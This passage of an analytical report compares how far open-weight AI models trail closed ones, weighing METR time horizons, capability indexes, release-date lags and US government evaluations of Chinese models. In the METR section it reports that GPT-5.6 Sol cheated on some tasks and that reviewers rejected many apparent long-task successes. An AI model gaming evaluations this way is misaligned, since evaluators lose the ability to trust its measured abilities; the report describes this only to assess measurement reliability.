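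The 4.4-month estimate depends on how Mozilla handled the lack of recent METR data on open-weight models. If the open trend rests on METR's measurements alone and the lag is the distance between the two trend lines on 1 September, the open line runs more than nine months past its last data point and assumes that the horizon of open models grew about fivefold in that time. The lines converge, and they put the lag at about eight months in November 2025, when METR last added an open-weight model, so nearly half of the lag would have disappeared through extrapolation. If Mozilla instead measured the lag over the period with data on both sides, it didn't need to extrapolate, but 4.4 months would then describe 2025 and be of little use for judging Kimi K3. Mozilla also names Epoch AI among its sources, so it may have used benchmark scores where METR's measurements were missing. In that case, its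 estimate is less independent of Epoch's than it appears.

Mozilla's reference point for closed models is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The interval spans three and a half doublings, or 19 months of progress at Mozilla's rate for closed models. METR first reported 14.5 hours and lowered the figure in March after finding an error in its statistics. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and, for many of those, the time a human would need is a guess.

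The choice of tasks alone can shift the result by as much as the whole lag. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that excluding them made little difference to most models' horizons but cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well, apparently legitimately, on a public set of research-engineering tasks. A 40% cut equals four months of progress at Mozilla's doubling time for closed models. Fitting a trend through many models reduces the effect of such a change, but less so when the affected model is one of the most recent.

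Errors in the human times are less of a worry here. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's whole analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but it would affect open and closed models alike, so most of it would cancel in the ratio. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, which would change Mozilla's lag by less than half a month. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the worst case, where closed models get the largest increase and open models the smallest, this would add about one month to the lag.

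The 12-hour figure Mozilla used for the frontier was already out of date. In May METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 17.4 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55.1. If closed models had doubled their horizon every 5.5 months from Opus 4.6 onwards, they would have reached 25 to 30 hours by 1 September, or 32 to 38 hours at METR's faster rate. METR could not check such numbers with the tasks it had. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still found no upper bound on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend.

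Later that month METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but considered none of these estimates robust. At Mozilla's rate for closed models, going from 11.3 to 71 hours would take nearly 15 months. Cheating affects other models' scores too. METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

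Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months comes from tasks whose results a computer can verify, and the lag on work that calls for judgment could be longer or shorter. In November METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

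Converting horizons into months could also give a different lag for everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant factor would cancel out in the ratio between two models' horizons. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons in real work double more slowly, the same ratio between two models corresponds to more months.

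Mozilla supports its estimate with Epoch's average lag of four months, and Tom's Hardware repeats the comparison. The agreement is weak support because Epoch's average stops in May, before either Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 came out, and because the strict rule gives an average of six months instead.

A reasonable central guess is therefore 4.4 months, with a wide margin of error. Using METR's faster doubling time would shorten the lag to a little over three months. If the trend for open models has slowed since November 2025, the lag could be as long as eight months.

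### Points, prices and Elo

Mozilla also compares open and closed models on measures that don't involve time. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open model on 1 September was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of its price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of that model's price. NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report gives the gap as four points, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 61. In July Mozilla had put the performance gap at "just 3%", which is not the same as three points, because three points on a score of about 60 are 5%.

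These gaps are in scores, and a small score gap can mean a long lag in time. Kimi K3 was only three or four points behind the leader on 1 September, but closed models had first reached its level more than four months earlier, according to Raschka's dates, which come from a related index. A 40% discount matters to buyers but doesn't show when a closed model was equally good.

Mozilla puts the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 at five points on Epoch's index, and also cites Epoch's average gap of eight points and four months. Even under Epoch's lenient rule, Kimi K3 was more than four months behind on 1 September, not the two and a half months that scaling the average down to five points would give. Scaling doesn't work here because only the figure in months includes an allowance for statistical error.

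For professional knowledge work, Mozilla cites a test called GDPval-AA v2, on which Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. On the standard Elo scale, that lead means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Converting the lead into months would require a history of the ratings. If closed models took a year to gain their last 92 points, for example, the lag would be a year.

The lag also differs between kinds of work. Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website and interface code that developers judge blind, so the lag on that test was zero. It was half a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work, 88.3 to 88.8, and more than five points behind Fable 5 on a set of real software-engineering problems. The widest difference Mozilla reports is in finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%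 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Mozilla notes that most of the task-by-task results come from tests by the models' developers.

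## Release dates: looking back for the first model with the same score

Turning a difference in points into months requires a history of scores on one scale. Sebastian Raschka's estimate of 3 December 2026 relies almost entirely on such a history. For each major open-weight release since May 2024, Raschka counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had at least as high a score and the day the weights became public.

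| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
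| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |

Raschka names the closed model only for the last two rows. The closed models in the other three are inferred, but the inference is fairly safe because counting back by the published lag gives a day on which OpenAI released a leading model.

### A scale that outlasts its tests

The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs benchmarks itself and publishes the results. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the weight. When the leading models get close to full marks on a test, the firm replaces it with a harder one. The index's published version history goes back to January 2024 and includes four new versions in September 2026 alone.

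Harder tests push scores down. The blogger datamager noticed in August 2026 that the index's top score was 61, down from 69 a year earlier, even though OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. With version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, the top score was 58. Comparing the scores as published would therefore put the best model of August 2025 well ahead of every model of October 2026.

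The score gap also depends on which tests the index includes. Version 5 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed furthest on two tests added in that version, HLE-Diamond (very hard exam questions) and Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks). It had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work that was already in the index.

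Artificial Analysis could run every old model on the new tests, but that is expensive and some old models are no longer on sale. In notes to a gallery of open-weight models, Raschka (2026) counted 87 models with a page at Artificial Analysis and only 15 with a version 5 score on 2 November. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, switched from the Intelligence Index to Epoch's index that month because too few models had version 5 scores.

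Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, which Raschka used, together with version 5. The firm describes the index as one scale "that stays consistent over time". It scores models on the firm's own tests using item response theory, as Epoch's index does, so a hard new test doesn't lower every model's score.

Artificial Analysis plots each model in its Progress Index charts at its best-scoring effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. This favours models that can use a lot of computing power. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which costs a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 46 falls between the two. Raschka's lags are therefore based on each model's best score, regardless of cost.

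### Lags at release and on later days

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon Ergo had 323. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days had passed since its weights came out, and Ergo's had grown from 175 to 177 in two days.

A model's lag is smallest on the day its weights come out, so lags measured at release are minimums. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release on 27 July and 194 days behind by 3 November, the day before its successor's weights appeared. The lag of the better Kimi model, averaged over every day from 27 July to 3 December, was about 129 days, or a little over four months, although the two releases in that period had lags of 95 and 64 days. The average would be somewhat lower if Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on this index. Epoch's figures are also averages over days, so 129 days is the comparable figure.

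Raschka's selection of models also makes the lags look short, because the list contains flagship releases, and a model usually gets that label for coming close to the frontier. Raschka puts the lag at release at roughly two to six months. A co-founder of Artificial Analysis, in a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, gave a range of three to nine months since mid-2023. The two ranges are compatible if the talk included the periods between releases, when the lag grows, and Raschka measured it only at releases, when it is lowest.

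Dating models by when their weights were released has the opposite effect. It adds 12 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release and 11 to Kimi K3's, because Moonshot's customers could use both models before anyone could download them. The weights date, which Raschka uses, is right for someone who wants to run a model on their own machines, but the launch date is better for judging how far Moonshot's engineers are behind Anthropic's.

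On 27 October, in the middle of those 12 days, the choice greatly affected the score gap. Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, 12 points behind the leader, but noted that its weights were not out yet. The best models people could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were 26 points behind.

### How much one point can matter

Raschka's rule is nearly the same as Epoch's strict rule, so their different results for Kimi K3 come mainly from using different indexes. On its launch day, 16 July, Kimi K3 was 134 days behind on Epoch's index and 84 days behind on the Progress Index. Epoch's data put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, ahead of Kimi K3, but on the Progress Index no closed model reached Kimi K3's level until late April. Epoch's lenient rule gives 85 days, but Raschka's similar figure doesn't support that rule, because it comes from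 ranking the models differently and not from allowing for error.

Raschka treats the scores as exact, which is risky because closed models improve in jumps. Claude Fable 5 scored at least as high as Ergo (323 points) but lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro (337), so its score must lie between 323 and 336. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which scored 368 in November, the frontier rose by about six to nine points a month. At that pace, one point corresponds to three to five days.

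Suppose Fable 5 scored 336. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored one point less, Fable 5 would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64. If other closed models from the summer scored between Fable 5 and Kimi, the lag would change in smaller steps. An error in the score could also shorten Kimi's lag. If Fable 5.1 scored exactly 337, one more point for Kimi would move the starting date forward to the release of the next closed model to score above 337.

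Errors of a point or more are likely. In November, for example, Artificial Analysis regraded all models on CritPt, a physics test, after the test's developers had improved the grading. Epoch's index includes estimates of such errors. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the Bayesian model behind the current version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. With similar estimates for the Progress Index, Raschka could have given probabilities for both 64 and 148 days.

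Raschka's three-month gap between the Chinese and American open-weight leaders is an even clearer case. Subtracting one lag from the other gives 84 days, the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The gap would still have been three months if Ergo had scored anywhere from just above the best closed model of May up to Fable 5's level. At the frontier's recent pace, Kimi's 14-point lead corresponds to one and a half to two and a half months.

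One advantage of Raschka's method over comparing points is that it uses only the order of the models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from their benchmark results to measure how fast prices were falling. Leaving out the benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them enough to shift the estimated price trend, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49. A similar change to the Progress Index could turn the 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 into 20 or 40 points. The 93 days would stay the same unless two closely matched models swapped places.

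### Benchmarks and their eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and two colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject measuring the gap on one set of tests. They argue that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". People design a benchmark to tell the models of the day apart. Developers then work on it until the best models all score near the top, and people lose interest in it.

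They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning, and the current agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. In their account, a closed lab starts each era with an advance that puts it far ahead, and the other developers work out what it did and reproduce it. The gap therefore opens and closes in cycles, which a single trend line through all three eras would hide.

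Instead, they measured each era separately. They chose the era's leading open and closed models and a few benchmarks that people cared about at the time, ran most of the tests themselves, and combined the results into one score per model. The benchmarks for the early scaling era were GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams). They measured how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

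Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and call the trend "remarkably consistent". That seems too strong. The 4.8 months are 56% of 8.5 months, but the six months are 71%, and a trend across three eras with one or two comparisons in each could easily be chance.

Closed labs also sped up. By the same analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. So although open models caught up in less time in the agentic era, closed labs made about three or three and a half releases in the meantime, compared with about two in the reasoning era.

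This method depends on the choice of benchmarks as much as any index does, and the analysts say they relied partly on personal taste. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, which would make its lag at most 48 days when its weights came out, about half of Raschka's 95. But they preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to benchmarks being a weak proxy for real work.

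The argument about eras still partly applies to the Progress Index. Like Epoch's index, it can link old tests to new ones through models that took both, so it can keep measuring progress after the old tests become too easy. But the new tests also measure something different, and linking them to the old ones doesn't correct for that. Because the index gives each model a single number, it has to treat exam questions in 2024 and week-long office projects in 2026 as easier and harder versions of the same thing.

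An exercise from June 2026 shows how much this can hide. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) looked back through the Intelligence Index in the same way as Raschka. The lag of open-weight models had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, didn't believe the forecast and repeated the calculation separately for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag across them was flat, at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka's count for the best open-weight model was 93 days.

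The argument about eras matters less for any single lag in Raschka's list, because each lag compares an open-weight model with a closed model at most six months older, and models that close in age have usually been tested on many of the same benchmarks. Comparisons of lags from distant years are much less reliable. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in 2026, but they were behind at different kinds of work, so the two numbers are poor evidence that the lag has stayed the same.

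## United States government tests of Chinese models

On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It tests the models itself and doesn't rely on scores that developers report. Its estimate, which rests partly on private benchmarks, is twice Epoch AI's average lag of four months. Four weeks later, Epoch AI warned that its average might be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

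### From solved tasks to a score

CAISI uses item response theory, as Epoch does, but fits it to single tasks where Epoch fits it to whole benchmarks. The fullest account of the method is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Each AI model has a capability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) ÷ 400))*

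CAISI writes the formula in other units, but this version uses the scale of CAISI's charts. Every 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. CAISI calls its scores Elo, after the chess rating system, which works the same way.

CAISI estimates the capabilities and the difficulties together, as Epoch does. The May fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI weights all fields equally, and all benchmarks equally within each field, so that 285 hacking puzzles don't outweigh 30 mathematics problems.

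Epoch's formula has a slope that gives some benchmarks more influence than others, but CAISI's does not. If two models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted share of successes gets the higher score, regardless of which tasks it solved.

In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460 points, 460 ÷ 400 is 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14. GPT-5.5 therefore had 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 999 points, had about three times V4's odds. How much that matters depends on how hard the task is:

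| If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Opus 4.6 solves it | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 26% of the time | 61% of the time |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

These percentages follow from the formula and apply to single tasks. The gap can look smaller in benchmark averages. Suppose V4 solves half the tasks in a benchmark 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times V4's odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 80%, which is only four times the odds of 50%.

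### DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure the setup wasn't lowering the model's scores.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
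| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
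| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| CAISI's combined score | All five | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

Two of the nine benchmarks have questions that are not public. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and calls the part CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. The other seven are public: one of hacking puzzles, one of bug reports from well-known software projects, two of science questions and three of competition mathematics.

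V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, the three in mathematics and FrontierScience, but its combined score was 199 points lower. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than seven on any of the other six, so nearly all of the difference in the combined score must come from those three tests. V4 was still the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that it scored about 200 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which means roughly triple the odds of success.

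The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI's finding that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, an older American model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 260 days, or eight and a half months, later, on 24 April 2026. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models and concluded that the American line "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

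According to CAISI, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, on the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose. The choice of tests alone therefore changed V4's measured lag from two months to eight.

CAISI describes a roughly constant American lead and reports no test of whether the American trend line is steeper than the Chinese one. The score gap can make the lag seem to be widening, because GPT-5.5, released the day before V4, scored 261 points more than Opus 4.6. That release made the gap much larger but did not change the lag.

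### Secret questions, chosen tests and a government tester

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, and in May the agency had not yet published the detailed description it was planning. Any private benchmark has this drawback, because it keeps its questions secret to stop developers from training on them. The secrecy matters less here because V4's largest deficit was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. However, CAISI ran V4 on only some of that benchmark's puzzles and estimated the rest from the fitted model. GLM-5.2, which has a directly measured score on the same benchmark, was still 31 points behind GPT-5.5.

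The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Half of the weight in CAISI's nine-benchmark suite falls on the three tests where V4 was far behind, with a fifth on the hacking test, a fifth on ARC-AGI-2 and a tenth on PortBench. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked them because V4 did badly on them. The three tests are also easy to defend as the hardest to train towards and the furthest from a perfect score (several of the mathematics results are so close to 100% that they barely separate the models). But someone who wants a model for science or mathematics would weight the tests differently and get a shorter lag.

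CAISI's older results also raise a question about the match with GPT-5. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, CAISI listed GPT-5's scores on eight benchmarks. Four of them reappear in the V4 evaluation:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (2025 evaluation) | Kimi K2 Thinking (2025 evaluation) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026 evaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 56% | 74% |
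| GPQA | 87% | 84% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 84% | 97% |

V4 is ahead of GPT-5 on all four. If the two models are equal overall, either V4 did worse on some of the other tests or CAISI changed its setup between the two evaluations. A changed setup could account for some of the difference. In July, CAISI found that one change to the prompt's wording moved GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. But a changed setup is unlikely to explain all 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified. "Similar to GPT-5" is thus an average over very uneven abilities, and V4 is probably better than GPT-5 at mathematics and at fixing ordinary software bugs.

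The stated margin of 28 points either way doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty. It presumably reflects the error from having a limited number of tasks, not how much the result would change with another sensible set of benchmarks. The margin is narrow because the estimate uses hundreds of tasks. If GPT-5 scored about 800, as the match implies, the American frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

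CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its press release for the first of these evaluations, in September 2025, quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". This is a good reason to read CAISI's summaries with care, but the measurements themselves show little sign of bias. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using the prompt that Zhipu recommends, which raised the model's scores.

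Two organizations outside the US government got similar results. Epoch's US–China study put the mean lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, one month less than CAISI's figure. UK AISI, using a narrower set of hacking tasks, matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did.

CAISI's capability tests in July favoured the American models in one respect. It tested versions of them without the outer layer of safeguards, which would have blocked some of the hacking tasks. This is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but it means that some of the scores belong to versions that ordinary customers can't buy.

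### Four months and eight in the same spring

Epoch found a lag of four months and CAISI found eight. Most of the difference probably comes from how each counted the months, rather than from their use of different tests.

CAISI counted from the day GPT-5 came out. Epoch counts from the last day on which the frontier was still at the follower's level, which for GPT-5's level was 17 November 2025 on Epoch's index. A model that equals GPT-5 and came out on 24 April 2026 was 158 days behind by that definition, or a little over five months. The same match between V4 and GPT-5 therefore gives either five months or eight and a half. (The frontier may have moved past GPT-5 on a different date on CAISI's scale, which would change the lower figure.)

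CAISI's trend lines lengthen the lag in a similar way, since a line keeps rising even when the actual frontier does not. Measuring along a trend line in Epoch's data gives almost the same result as CAISI's. Epoch's trend reached Kimi K2.6's level 232 days before Moonshot released the model. V4 came out four days later and scores lower on Epoch's index, so it was at least 236 days, or nearly eight months, behind the trend.

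| Results used | How the lag is counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, V4 Pro | from the release of GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| Epoch, V4 Pro | from the date the trend line reached its level | at least 7.8 months |
| Epoch, average for January to May | from the last day the frontier was no better (strict rule) | 6 months |
| CAISI's match with GPT-5, Epoch's dates | from the last day the frontier was no better | 5.2 months |
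| Epoch, average for January to May | the same, with an allowance for statistical error (lenient rule) | 4 months |

Two smaller differences remain. Epoch's allowance for error lowers its average by two months, while CAISI makes no such allowance. They also assessed different lagging models, because Epoch's May study had no score for V4 and used Kimi K2.6 in its last weeks.

If the lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's level, five or six months fits both sets of results for V4 better than either headline estimate. Eight months is too long, and four months is too short because of the lenient rule.

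### The series from 2025 to late 2026

CAISI has stated a lag in months for general capability only once, for V4. In its other evaluations, it compares scores or names a similar American model.

CAISI's first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which covered security and censorship as well as ability. CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

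CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it, and published the results on 12 December. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores don't fit that description very well. Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on one of the two hacking tests and the same on the other, and gained about seven points on both mathematics tests. It beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests, 93% to 92%, but trailed it on the other seven benchmarks, by 15 points on one hacking test and by more than 33 on the other.

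CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. CAISI described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI considered it probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

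It would be tempting to conclude that the Chinese frontier had moved up from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in less than two months. The scores outside hacking show hardly any movement:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
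| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 beat V4 by about seven points on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Otherwise the two are never much more than two points apart, mostly within the margins of error, and V4 is slightly ahead on two of the seven. CAISI also changed the suite. It dropped abstract reasoning, and with it ARC-AGI-2, so the weight of each of the remaining four fields rose from a fifth to a quarter. It also added a second hacking benchmark, for which V4 has no score.

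It is hard to tell how much of the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 comes from a better Chinese model and how much from the new test suite. To separate the two, CAISI would have to score both Chinese models on the same tests and name the American model closest to each. Until then, the two matches are weak evidence that the lag shrank between May and July.

The July comparison also includes Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had offered this model only to selected defenders of computer systems. Including a restricted model raises the top of the American range and can change the slope of a trend line, but it does not affect the finding that GLM-5.2 resembles GPT-5.2.

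There is no general-capability result for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the model's weights were released. Its chart of "aggregate capabilities" combines only hacking tasks, though it looks much like the general charts for V4 and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's place on the chart rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests that UK AISI and CAISI could run. They found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and significantly worse than the best American models, and gave no lag in months.

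CAISI published one more evaluation of a Chinese model that autumn. Fasano and colleagues report that it came out on 17 September and tested the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In early December it was still the newest evaluation of a Chinese model in the list of updates kept by NIST, which now calls the agency CAISSI. The US government's latest published measurement of a Chinese model's general capability was therefore still the one for GLM-5.2, a model that came out before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

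## Tests of cyber capability

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models after GLM-5.2 covered only hacking. The lag in hacking approximates how long defenders have between when a closed model gains a new skill and when anyone can download a model with that skill. AISI calls this a preparation time. During that time, software companies can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their own products, while its developer watches for misuse and bans offenders. Once a model with the same skill is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards.

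Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long such a window lasts. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model on 7 April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers consider GLM-5.3 similarly strong at building complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so the defenders had a head start of 143 days, just under five months. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people worry about open ones, but the benchmark scores below also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview.

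The window defenders have to prepare differs slightly from the lag. It opens when defenders get access to a model, even if the public does not, and closes when an open model's weights are released, rather than when that model launches. Its length is known only afterwards. A lag measured today shows how long defenders had to prepare for the skills open models have now, but the skills of today's best closed model may take more or less time to spread.

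### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of the open-weight lag, which it put at four to seven months based on two kinds of test.

Each of the 70 narrow tasks tests a specific skill. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little knowledge of security (18 tasks) to ten or more years in the field (eight tasks). Each model got five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are both four months older.

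In the longer tests, called cyber ranges, a model has to carry out an entire attack on a simulated network by itself. The range for which AISI published details, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
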